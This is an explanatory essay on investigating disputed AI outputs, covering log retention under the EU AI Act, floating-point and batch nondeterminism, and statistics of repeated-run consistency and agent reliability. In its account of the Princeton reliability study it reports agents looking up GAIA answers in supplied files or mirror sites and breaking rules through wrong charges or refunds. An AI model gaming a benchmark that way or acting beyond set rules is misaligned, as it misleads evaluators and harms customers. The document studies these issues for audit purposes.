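Disputes about an AI system usually concern something it did months earlier. Suppose that on 3 March a resident asks her council's benefits assistant, "Can I get housing benifit if I study part time?" It answers that she can't, so she doesn't apply. In late September a welfare adviser tells her that she had been eligible, and she asks the council to backdate her claim. The council replies that the rules on its website are correct. An investigator has to establish what the assistant told her in March, and why.

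To reproduce the assistant's answer, the investigator finds the record of the conversation, restores the assistant to its state on 3 March, asks the question again and compares the two answers. Any of these steps can go wrong. Reproducing a score from the lender's classifier is easy, because the classifier is a small model on the lender's own machines. Running the stored version on the original application should give the same score, except perhaps in the last few decimal places.

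### From the complaint to a second answer

If the chats are anonymous, even finding the record is difficult. The resident remembers only the week and roughly what she typed, which may match six conversations. A reference number at the end of each chat would mostly solve this. The firm and the council both have an interest in the outcome, so neither should be able to edit the log.

To restore the assistant, the firm reinstalls the instructions, filter and rule store it used in March, and selects the same version of the supplier's language model. The rule store is easy to overlook. If staff overwrite a page whenever a rule changes, only September's text survives. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents with persistent memory, likewise notes that an auditor can inspect only what a system contains now, unless the system recorded at the time where its information came from.

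The investigator should then ask the question in two ways. In the first test, the investigator gives the model the exact pages it received in March, as recorded in the log. If the wrong answer comes back, the investigator can check whether the rule for part-time students was missing from those pages or out of date. In the second, the restored assistant searches the rule store for itself. If it fetches different pages from those in the log, the restoration is incomplete, and even a matching answer would be weak evidence.

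An assistant's explanation of why it gave an answer is poor evidence, although asking for one is quicker than reproducing the output. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents built on language models, finds that an agent's own rationale is the most detailed account of a decision but also the least reliable. The survey proposes an audit record in which every field except the rationale comes from sources the agent cannot change.

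### What the record has to contain

| Item | What to keep | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The exact question, with its spelling mistakes, and all earlier messages in the chat | The investigator tests a tidier question, and the misspelling may have caused the error |
| Model version | The supplier's full version name and the date | The second run may use a newer model, so a correct answer now is no evidence about March |
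| Prompt | The standing instructions and the complete text sent to the model | Nobody can tell whether an instruction to be brief cut out the exception for students |
| Retrieved documents | The passages themselves, not just links | The links lead to today's rules |
| Tool results | Whatever each tool returned, including error messages | A failed lookup looks like a successful one |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, random seed and any limit on the candidate words | An unlucky draw looks like a consistent error |
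| Software | Versions of the assistant's code, its filter and the program that runs the model | A filter that altered the answer goes unnoticed |
| Hardware | Type and number of processors, and the numerical precision | The text may differ although everything else matches |

The firm can record most of this itself, and it probably already keeps old versions of its code, as AI Verify's version-control items call for. But the supplier runs the language model and may not disclose its serving software or hardware. The version name in the log is also only the supplier's label, so the firm needs separate tests to confirm which model produced the output.

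Reproducing an output requires a record of how its files are connected, as well as the files themselves. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) tested this on 44 runs of AI agents that develop trading strategies, using a language model as an auditor to locate particular pieces of evidence. When the files were ordered by stage and linked, the auditor found all the evidence, and all 44 decisions could be replayed. It found 43.2% of the evidence when the same files were in no order and 27.6% when it had only the final files. No decision could be replayed in either case. The auditor had a limited number of lookups, so a patient human might have found more in the unordered files. Still, the firm would be wise to give each answer an identifier that also appears on its prompt, retrieved pages and tool results.

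Logging software can also destroy evidence. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) measured how often agents repeated their decisions. When an agent's decision changed between runs, the test software rewrote the log and left the tool outputs empty. An investigator would most want to know whether the evidence had supported the decision in these cases, but without the tool outputs nobody could check.

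Software can replay a run without calling the model. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes software that stores every response from the model and the tools. During a replay, it compares each new request with the recorded requests and returns the stored response when they match. The paper calls a successful replay in its strict mode a proof that the run is reproducible, but such a replay shows only that the ordinary software around the model reaches the same state when it receives the same responses. For the March answer, a replay would reveal a filter that deleted a sentence, but not whether the model would write that sentence again.

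*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that traceability does not require an identical second run, but does require an organisation to retain the inputs, the files and outside systems involved, the check the result passed, and the result itself. This seems right for explaining one answer. If the log shows that the assistant fetched a page about full-time students, the investigator has a likely cause without running anything. But the log of one conversation can't show how often the mistake happens.

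### What the AI Act requires companies to keep

According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the Act requires high-risk systems to automatically log events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications (unplanned changes after release that call for a new assessment), to the provider's monitoring after release, and to the deployer's monitoring in use. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

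For every other high-risk system, Article 12 does not mention prompts, model versions or outputs. A provider could argue that a log of times, errors and alerts is enough, but an investigator could not use that log to reproduce any of the system's answers.

The rules on how long to keep logs are also fairly loose. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other EU or national law, particularly data-protection law, can change this. datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* explains that providers have a matching duty. Providers must also tell deployers how to collect, store and interpret the logs, and give authorities access to them during an inquiry. If the lender is a financial institution under EU financial services law, it keeps its logs with the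 documents that law requires it to keep.

Providers must keep documents much longer. Article 18, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping*, requires them to keep the technical documentation, quality-management documents, relevant decisions of outside assessment bodies and the declaration of conformity for ten years. The list includes neither the logs nor the model. Three years after a disputed answer, an authority could therefore receive a full description of the assistant but no record of what it told anyone.

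If the benefits assistant counts as high-risk, the six-month minimum for keeping the logs from 3 March ends on 3 September, a few weeks before the resident complains. The council could say it kept the logs for the minimum period. She could reply that six months is not "appropriate" for advice on benefits if people can challenge a decision after that. Her reading is better, because a log deleted before the dispute can begin is of little use, but the Act does not settle the point.

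The European Commission's *Article 73* page states that a provider must investigate a serious incident without delay after reporting it. During the investigation, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authorities. The firm should therefore experiment on a copy. One wrong answer about housing benefit may not qualify as a serious incident, but the same precaution makes sense for an ordinary complaint. The European Union's 2026 amendment also lets the Commission's AI Office order companies it supervises to retain data and documents, though such an order helps only if it arrives before the logs expire.

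### Privacy and the price of storage

A record complete enough to replay an output is also a detailed file on a person, because residents tell the assistant about illnesses, debts and separations. EU data-protection law allows organisations to keep personal data only as long as they need it for their stated purpose. The council would be holding thousands of people's medical details in case of an appeal, though nearly all of them will never make one.

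Deleting names from a stored prompt does not always make it anonymous. "I look after my son, who has cystic fibrosis, in the flat above the bakery" identifies somebody without naming them. Removing the identifying details too may remove words that affected the answer.

A reasonable compromise is to keep the full conversation, with restricted access, until the deadline for a challenge has passed, then delete everything except the verdict and the version numbers. If a complaint arrives before then, the council keeps the full record until it has settled the case. The assistant could also offer residents a copy of the answer with its reference number, since they have the most reason to keep one.

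Storage cost is a weaker objection. If a conversation and its retrieved pages take up 50 kilobytes, 100,000 conversations a year take up 5 gigabytes. A language model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, so anyone who has a copy can afford to keep every version. The cost becomes serious if the firm stores the probability of every candidate word. With 128,000 candidates at each of 500 steps, and two bytes for each probability, one answer takes up 128 megabytes and a year's answers nearly 13 terabytes. Storing only the five most likely candidates at each step takes about 20 kilobytes per answer, and it is worth doing because the firm can then check whether another verdict was almost as likely as a wrong one the model gave.

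### Why temperature zero does not fix the text

Suppose the record is perfect and the investigator has restored everything in it. The second answer may still differ from the first. One reason is sampling. At each step, the model gives every candidate token (a word or piece of a word) a score $z_i$, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

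$T$ is the temperature. Lowering it concentrates the probability on the tokens with the highest scores. The formula is undefined at zero, so the software takes the top-scoring token instead. Because this involves no random draw, many people believe that temperature zero guarantees identical text.

It would if the scores were always the same. They vary slightly because computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers affects the total. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give a small example in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in language models. The next number that BF16 can represent after 1 is 1.0078125, and everything in between rounds to one or the other. Adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in two orders gives

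$$(0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 \;\rightarrow\; 1.0078125, \qquad (0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 \;\rightarrow\; 1.$$

The two small numbers add up to 0.0043, just over half the gap between 1 and the next number the format can represent, so adding their sum to 1 rounds up. If they are added to 1 one at a time, each is rounded away because it is less than half the gap. In FP32, a 32-bit format with much finer steps, both orders give the same result.

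Such differences matter when two tokens are almost tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On a different set-up, the same model gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so at temperature zero it wrote a different word. Because each later word depends on the ones before it, the two answers could then diverge further.

### Batches, and eighty versions of one answer

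Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of addition to the scheduling of parallel threads on the graphics processor (GPU). The AI company Thinking Machines Lab quotes and disputes this claim in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). If thread timing were the cause, repeating one calculation on the same GPU should sometimes give a different result. The lab repeated a large matrix multiplication 1,000 times and got exactly the same numbers each time. It explains that a language model producing text normally uses no operation whose result depends on which thread finishes first.

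According to the lab, the same request can produce different outputs mainly because the number of other requests on the server varies. A server processes requests in batches for efficiency. When a batch is small, the software may split a long sum between several processor cores to keep them all busy. When a batch is large, it may give each core a whole sum. The two methods add the same numbers in different orders, which can change the rounding and therefore the answer.

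This explanation fits Yuan and colleagues' results, since they changed the batch size and the hardware between runs. It also matters to the investigator because a batch is a definite set of requests, whereas thread timing would be impossible to record. But recreating the March batch exactly would require the questions that the supplier's other customers sent at the same moment, and no supplier should hand those over.

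Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open-weight model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token they diverged: 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City", both of which are correct.

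The lab then replaced the routines that add up numbers with "batch-invariant" ones, which add in the same order however many requests arrive. Suppose a sum has 1,000 terms. The standard software might split it evenly among the free cores, making four groups of 250 if four cores are free. The new routine always makes three groups of 256 and one of 232. With this change, all 1,000 answers were identical.

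The fix slowed the server. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds on the standard software and 55 seconds on the first deterministic version. A better routine for one of the calculations reduced that to 42 seconds, about 60% longer than the standard software took.

### Precision, hardware and reasoning models

Yuan and colleagues ran four small models at temperature zero on 12 set-ups, covering every combination of two GPU types, two GPU counts (two or four), and three batch sizes. Two of the models were reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer. For one of these, a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek, outputs diverged across set-ups on more than 90% of the problems in a mathematics benchmark when it ran in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

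On a set of competition problems, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 set-ups in BF16 and zero in FP32. The set has only 30 problems, so each one is worth more than three points. On the larger benchmark, the standard deviation was about one point. Models that did not reason at length varied less on the competition problems, with standard deviations just under two points. Long reasoning gives a rounding error more chances to change a token, and Yuan and colleagues also found that the two most likely tokens were often nearly tied in reasoning models.

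Calculating everything in FP32 doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues propose a compromise called LayerCast, which stores the model in 16 bits and converts each part to 32 bits just before using it. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged, and memory use was 34% lower than with full FP32.

Batch-invariant routines make the text identical, but only on the same software and hardware, so they are more useful to an investigator who has the original machines. Higher precision makes divergence rare, though still possible, even when the hardware changes, so it is more useful to an investigator who must use different machines. Neither helps reproduce the March answer if the firm switches it on in September, because the server that produced that answer ran without it. The investigator would then get a stable answer that might differ from the one the resident saw.

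### The falling cost of identical text

The developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, soon built a deterministic mode on the lab's work, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). It slowed shared servers. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that when one request out of 11 needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use slower routines, and total output fell by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) measured losses of up to 74%.

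Researchers have since found methods with less overhead. LLM-42 generates text at normal speed, recalculates it in a fixed order of addition and discards any tokens that don't match. CoRun pads batches with dummy entries so that the software always sees the same batch size. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Detent* that many fast routines are already batch-invariant, and that outputs vary because the software switches between routines as the load changes. Detent holds constant the few values that control the switching. In tests on two large open-weight models, it took 4% to 17% longer per token than standard software, while the existing deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long.

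Detent also works with random sampling. Xin and colleagues generated 512 answers at temperature 1 with recorded seeds (the starting values for the random numbers) and reproduced every one exactly in different batches. They did this with three models. Temperature zero is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for identical text.

The guarantee holds only for one model, one installation and one set of Detent settings, so the record should include those settings too. A different number of GPUs can change the text, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) also lists GPU models, driver versions and library updates as causes. The firm also can't install Detent on a server it doesn't run, so it would have to find a supplier that offers deterministic answers or run an open-weight model itself.

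### Identical output, same decision, same finding

Whether the investigator has reproduced the March answer depends on what has to match. The strictest standard requires identical output. A looser one requires the same decision, such as "not eligible", but allows different wording. The loosest requires only the same overall finding about the system, such as an error rate of about 6%.

A system can fail badly if it must reproduce its exact text, yet pass easily if only its overall accuracy must hold steady. Xin and colleagues gave 1,319 school mathematics problems to Qwen3-30B, running on standard software at temperature zero, with 8 requests at a time, then 64, then all of them at once. The text changed on 790 problems (60%), and the final answer changed on 33 (2.5%). Overall accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%, although at least one of the answers to each of those 33 problems must have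 been wrong.

Comparing decisions requires care because a script usually has to extract them from the text. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, when the software could not find a decision in an agent's reply, it recorded a default such as "investigate", so two unreadable replies would count as agreement. If the council's script recorded "depends" whenever it couldn't find a verdict, the assistant would look more consistent than it was.

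### What an appeal, an inquiry and an audit need

An appeal needs the same-decision standard. The resident's exact words and the assistant's exact reply also matter, but they should come from the log, because a rerun can't establish what she read in March. Even if the restored assistant now answers correctly, she was still misinformed. A benefits officer decides whether she was eligible by applying the rules to her circumstances. A rerun is useful when the system itself makes the decision, as the lender's classifier does, because a refusal is hard to defend if the same form sometimes leads to an approval.

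Incident investigators have the best reason to want identical output, because they need to find the cause. They change one component at a time, for example by swapping the March rule page for a corrected one. If the restored assistant reproduces the March answer exactly, and its verdict changes only when the page does, the page was very probably the cause. If the verdict varies between runs with the same page, one changed answer is weak evidence, and the investigators need many runs with each page. An exact match also confirms that the firm restored the right versions. If the assistant never ran in a deterministic mode, investigators can only compare how often each verdict appears.

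An audit assesses whether a system is good enough in general, so reproducing the overall finding is usually sufficient. If one auditor finds wrong verdicts on 6% of questions and another finds 6.4%, the conclusion stands even if the errors are on different questions. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* sets a stricter standard for trading agents, under which an auditor given only the records should be able to reproduce a sampled decision or explain why the replay differs. This is a sensible check on the records, and the share of matching replays is also a useful finding. But if every sampled answer had to be reproduced word for word, most language models on standard software would fail over differences as harmless as "Queens" and "New York City".

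### Repeatable, wrong and fragile

Thinking Machines Lab considers it defeatist to tolerate unexplained variation, while *Stochastic CHAOS* argues against making deterministic output the goal. A draft European rule for drug manufacturing calls for deterministic models. The lab is right that identical runs make faults much easier to find. But determinism is not evidence that a system is correct or robust, and a regulator who treats it as such will be misled.

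In Xin and colleagues' tests, SGLang's deterministic mode produced the same text for Qwen3-30B at every load, and the model got the same 84 problems wrong every time. If a deterministic benefits assistant had the wrong rule for part-time students, it would mislead every student who typed the same question about it, whereas a variable one might mislead only some. But the deterministic error would be easier to discover, since anyone who repeated the question would see it.

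Determinism also does not protect against small changes in the question. A lookup table of approved answers is deterministic but still fails on the misspelling "housing benifit". A repeatable answer can also hide how close the decision was. If the words leading to "eligible" and "not eligible" have probabilities of 46.65% and 46.64%, a deterministic system will choose the same one every time on that installation, but an extra comma could reverse the choice.

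### When the supplier has retired the model

By September, the supplier may have withdrawn the language model that the assistant used in March. The firm can restore everything else, but the rented model existed only on the supplier's computers. The supplier will probably recommend a successor. The investigator could put the question to that model, but its answer would not show whether the old model had answered correctly or whether the two shared a fault.

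The appeal can still go ahead, because it depends on the log and the benefits rules. The inquiry can establish part of the cause. The investigator can read the retrieved pages, check whether the answer contradicted them, and replay the rest of the assistant with the model's recorded responses, but can no longer give the old model a corrected page to see whether the answer changes. If the council still has the logs, the investigator can search them for similar questions to estimate how many residents received the same wrong advice. An auditor can likewise mark a sample of logged answers but can't test the old model on new questions.

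The AI Act does little to prevent this. Article 18's list of what must be kept for ten years doesn't include the model, and Article 73 restricts what the provider does while investigating, not a supplier's routine withdrawal of an old version. If the assistant is high-risk, the firm could use the written agreement it must have with the supplier to ask for several months' notice of a withdrawal and continued access to old versions in disputed cases. A small firm may not have the bargaining power to get either. Canada's directive avoids the problem for software that a department can store. The firm could get the same protection by keeping a copy of an open-weight model, but it would have to pay to run it.

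If the firm has even a few weeks' notice, it should rerun every disputed question several times while the old model is still available, with corrected pages where it suspects an error in the rule store. It should also run the 200 test questions once more and keep the answers. Investigating complaints that arrive after the shutdown will still depend on the logs, so the council should not delete March's conversations just because the model that produced them is no longer available.

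## Measuring consistency over repeated runs

The lender's classifier returns the same score for the same form every time, so one run per application is enough to test it. The benefits assistant's answers vary from run to run. Asking each test question once still gives the firm a fair estimate of average accuracy, but the firm needs repeated runs to find out whether a resident who asks about part-time study always gets the right verdict or gets it nine times in ten.

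### How one average can hide two systems

Test results vary partly because some questions are harder than others (variation between cases) and partly because the assistant may answer one question correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday (variation between runs of one case). Let $p_i$ be the probability that the assistant answers question $i$ correctly, and $\mu$ the average of these probabilities over all questions. The variance of a single pass-or-fail result is then

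$$\mu(1-\mu) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(p_i)}_{\text{between cases}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]}_{\text{between runs of one case}}.$$

The intraclass correlation, $\rho$, is the share of this total variance that comes from differences between questions. It is 1 if every question either always passes or always fails, and 0 if every question has the same chance of passing.

Three other measures describe the repeated runs more directly. The agreement rate is the probability that two runs of a question give the same result, which is $p^2+(1-p)^2$ when the result is pass or fail. The probability of success in at least one of $k$ runs, often written pass@k, is $1-(1-p)^k$. The probability of success in all $k$ runs, written pass^k, is $p^k$. Testers calculate each measure for every question and then average over the questions.

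Suppose assistant A has a 90% chance of answering any given question correctly, independently on each run. Assistant B answers the same nine out of ten questions correctly on every run and always gets the tenth wrong.

| Measure | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement between two runs | 82% | 100% |
| Success in at least one of eight runs | Almost 100% | 90% |
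| Success in all eight runs | 43% | 90% |
| Intraclass correlation | 0 | 1 |

A test that runs each question once can't distinguish A from B. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) explains that the difference matters because developers can find and repair failures that always fall on the same tasks, but not failures that fall on different tasks each time. B is therefore the better product for the council once somebody has found the question it always fails.

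Real test results show the same pattern. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of its February 2026 publication on statistics for AI evaluation, compares two sets of reasoning problems on which a group of language models averaged roughly 83%. One set has word problems about small tables, and the other asks whether an argument is logically valid. The models answered each table problem more consistently, but the table problems varied more in difficulty.

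Measuring success in at least one of $k$ runs makes sense when something can pick out the good result, such as a program that tests ten drafts of a piece of code. It is misleading for the benefits assistant, because residents usually ask once and cannot tell which answer is right. A system that is right half the time on every question succeeds in at least one of eight runs on 99.6% of questions, and in all eight runs on 0.4%.

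Success in all $k$ runs can be estimated from a larger set of runs. If the assistant answers a question correctly in nine of ten runs, eight runs picked at random from those ten avoid the single failure 20% of the time, and 20% is the unbiased estimate for that question when $k = 8$. Calculating $0.9^8$ instead gives 43%, which overstates success because it treats the observed 90% as the exact probability.

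### Why repeats are not fresh evidence

Running 100 questions five times each produces 500 results, but they contain less information than 500 different questions would. If the assistant gets a question wrong because the rule store lacks the relevant page, it will probably get it wrong all five times. With $n$ questions, $T$ runs of each and an intraclass correlation of $\rho$, the results are worth

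$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nT}{1+(T-1)\rho}$$

independent runs. For 100 questions, five runs and a correlation of 0.6, this is $500/3.4$, or about 147. More repeats would barely help, since even an unlimited number would be worth only $100/0.6$, or about 167.

The formula follows from the variance of the average score, which Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, write as

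$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{nT},$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between cases and $\sigma_w^2$ the variance between runs of one case. Repeats reduce only the second term. For a fixed budget of $nT$ runs that term is constant, so the estimate of average accuracy is most precise when the tester uses as many different questions as possible. With a budget of 400 runs and $\sigma_b^2$ five times as large as $\sigma_w^2$, 100 questions run four times give a standard error 68% lower than ten questions run 40 times.

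Elsewhere in the same work, Mustahsan and colleagues contradict this formula by giving a standard error that treats all $nT$ results as independent. The mistake is easy to make. If the assistant averages 90% on the 100-question test, the wrong formula gives a 95% interval of about ±2.6 points, while the right one gives about ±4.8.

A narrower interval is correct if the tester wants to know only about those 100 questions. NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, performance on a test's fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, performance on the wider population of similar questions. Because the questions are fixed, their difficulty adds no uncertainty to benchmark accuracy. Only variation between runs counts, so the interval in the example shrinks to about 1.7 points. The council needs generalized accuracy because residents will ask questions that are not in the firm's test.

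The choice between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy can change the conclusion of a comparison. NIST analysed results from 22 models on three benchmarks and found that some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. It also fitted generalized linear mixed models, a standard statistical method that estimates each question's difficulty and each language model's ability together. This method gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but it requires more assumptions about the data.

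*PhysDesignBench* (November 2026), a benchmark of engineering design tasks, ran one coding agent three times. With the tasks held fixed, the 95% interval for the overall score was 0.305 to 0.326. This interval does not cover how the agent would do on other design tasks. The benchmark also reports a "consistency" version of the intraclass correlation, which ignores any shift that affects all tasks equally. If a problem with the supplier's servers lowered every score by five points one day, this measure would not change. A buyer who wants the same performance every week would need a measure of absolute agreement.

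Measuring consistency requires running each question at least twice. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft guide until 31 March 2026. According to Princeton University, the draft presented the number of runs per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers asked NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. Both positions are reasonable for different purposes, since a tester who wants only an average, and not a measure of consistency, should spend the budget on new questions.

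### Ruling out rare failures

A system that fails 1% of the time has a $0.99^{300}$, or 4.9%, chance of getting through 300 independent runs without a failure. A clean result in 300 runs therefore leaves a failure rate of up to about 1% possible at 95% confidence. In general, the upper limit after $n$ runs without a failure is

$$p_{\max} = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Getting the limit down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs.

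This holds only if the runs are independent, and repeated runs of the same few questions are not. Suppose a system always gives a wrong date for one deadline question in a hundred. A test of 300 different questions has about a 5% chance of missing the fault. Running 30 questions ten times each also produces 300 results, but has a 74% chance of missing it.

Repeating one question 300 times puts an upper bound on the failure rate for that exact wording, but provides no evidence about other questions. The bound may still be worth knowing if thousands of residents ask the question in those words.

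### The Princeton study of agent reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of repeated runs so far. It takes four dimensions of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people, and measures them with twelve metrics.

| Dimension | What the metrics measure | Main result |
|---|---|---|
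| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and use similar resources | Outcomes often changed, and agents chose similar actions but varied their order |
| Robustness | Accuracy after tool faults, changes in data formats and rewording, relative to normal accuracy | Most agents coped with faults and formats, but sensitivity to rewording varied widely |
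| Predictability | Whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and separates its successes from its failures | The match improved, but separation did not improve noticeably on one benchmark |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks set rules, and how severe the violations are | Newer models broke fewer rules, and wrong charges or refunds were the commonest violation |

The study covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ranged from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model worked as an agent on 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning, and on 26 tasks from τ-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service. τ-bench originally had 50 airline tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24 of them.

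Rabanser and colleagues ran every agent five times on each task, with the temperature at zero where the model allowed it. They then ran the tasks with reworded instructions, with altered data formats and with a 20% chance of a fault at each tool call. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

Outcome consistency is the average over tasks of $(2\hat p-1)^2$, where $\hat p$ is the share of a task's five runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if the agent succeeds in all five runs or in none, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It leaves out safety because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%.

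In Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, reliability rose more slowly than accuracy. It improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The least accurate agent succeeded on 16.7% of tasks and had a reliability score of 0.69, while the most accurate succeeded on 80.0% and had a reliability score of 0.85.

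These figures make the gap look larger than it is, because the reliability scores start much closer to their maximum. Between those two agents, the failure rate fell by about three quarters, while the distance from a perfect reliability score fell by about half, so reliability still lags. In *New Paper*, their blog post about the first version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a straight-line projection would bring agents to full reliability in three years. They doubt the projection because they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%.

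The consistency score also depends on accuracy. An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks can't score below 0.36, however much its results vary between runs, while one that succeeds on half of them can score close to zero. The tracker's results fit this pattern. The five agents with accuracy between 44% and 53% have outcome consistency of 0.55 to 0.73, and the four above 74% accuracy have 0.81 to 0.87. The least accurate agent scores 0.80, largely because it fails consistently. Part of the apparent trend in consistency may therefore come from differences in the models' accuracy.

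Another weakness is that the score only compares whether each run succeeded or failed, so an agent that gives five different wrong refunds for the same request counts as perfectly consistent. The council would want to compare the answers themselves, since a resident who gets two different wrong answers at least has a warning that something is wrong.

The first version of the study miscalculated this metric. It divided the sample variance of the runs by the largest variance possible at that success rate, which gave a ratio above 1 whenever the runs disagreed. Four successes in five runs therefore scored zero instead of 0.36. Four outside readers independently noticed the error, and the final version corrects the formula. Outsiders could check the calculation without running any agents because Princeton University had published the formula and the number of runs. The first version's consistency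 figures of 30% to 75% still circulate but are out of date.

The researchers also found that some agents could look up GAIA's answers in a file supplied with the task or on websites that host copies. They blocked both routes before the final runs, and the general trend held. The study is still limited because it used only one set of supporting software per benchmark and each τ-bench task counts for nearly four percentage points. It is good evidence that accuracy gains do not automatically bring equal gains in reliability, but the size of the gap depends on the metrics.

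Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would be reliable, but argue that current agents are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks. They add that reliability matters more when nobody checks the output. A coding assistant that succeeds 90% of the time can be useful because a programmer reviews its work, while the same rate may be unacceptable for a system that acts alone. The benefits assistant is closer to the system that acts alone, since no benefits officer reads its answers before residents do.

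### Whether better models are more consistent

Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways of solving a task. Mustahsan and colleagues had earlier reached an apparently opposite conclusion, that OpenAI's GPT-5 was both more capable and more consistent than GPT-4o. They ran GAIA questions 64 times each with both models, which could search the web. On the hardest level, GPT-4o was right 6.6% of the time with an intraclass correlation of 0.304, and GPT-5 was right 44.2% of the time with a correlation of 0.629.

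GPT-5 has the higher correlation between runs, but its results on a single question vary more than GPT-4o's. By the variance formula for pass-or-fail results, the variance between runs of one question is $(1-\rho)\mu(1-\mu)$, or about 0.043 for GPT-4o and 0.091 for GPT-5. Two runs of the same hard question therefore had different results about 9% of the time with GPT-4o and 18% of the time with GPT-5. GPT-5's correlation is higher because its questions differ more in how often it solves them, whereas GPT-4o fails nearly all of them. A user who repeats a question would see GPT-5 change between right and wrong more often, but GPT-5 would also be right far more often.

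Intraclass correlations from different studies may not even concern the same thing. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), the correlation measures how well a single run distinguishes agent configurations on one task, not how much the tasks differ in difficulty. Averaging $n$ runs raises this reliability to

$$\rho_n = \frac{n\rho}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

If a single run has a reliability of 0.3, a tester needs ten runs to reach 0.8. The paper also warns against pooling raw scores from several tasks, because differences between the tasks then look like differences between configurations. For the same reason, a firm comparing two versions of its assistant should compare them question by question.

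### When the grader varies too

In AI Verify Foundation's pilot, human reviewers and other language models were the two most common choices for judging whether answers were correct. A language model can mark the same answer right one time and wrong the next, and the test result then includes the grader's variation as if it were the system's.

Random grading errors have little effect on average accuracy but can greatly distort a measure of consistency. Suppose an assistant is always right, but its grader rejects 5% of correct answers at random. Its measured accuracy is 95%, but the measured share of questions it answers correctly in all eight runs is $0.95^8$, or about 66%, instead of 100%.

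A grader that misses failures weakens the bound on rare failures. If it detects only 80% of wrong deadlines, 300 runs without a reported failure limit the rate of reported failures to 1%, so the true rate could be as high as 1.25%. A grader that always accepts the same kind of wrong answer is worse, because more runs will not reveal those failures.

The firm can isolate the grader's random variation by saving the assistant's answers and grading each one several times. Since the answers are fixed, any disagreement comes from the grader. With $G$ gradings of each answer and independent grading errors of variance $\sigma_g^2$, the average score has variance

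$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{nT}+\frac{\sigma_g^2}{nTG}.$$

Without this step, variation in the system's answers stays mixed with variation in the marking. Mustahsan and colleagues used a language model to mark every answer, so their figures for variation between runs include any inconsistency in the marking. Rabanser and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge safety violations and list this as a limitation.

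The firm needs human judgement to find systematic errors, because regrading does not reveal them. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the EU in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends checking a language-model grader against people on a representative sample. It also suggests using several graders and measuring their agreement, keeping the graders' logs, and considering whether a rule-based grader would be enough. A rule-based grader would often be enough for the benefits assistant. If the firm has the assistant state its verdict in a fixed field, an ordinary script can compare it with the officers' verdict and will give the same answer the same mark every time.

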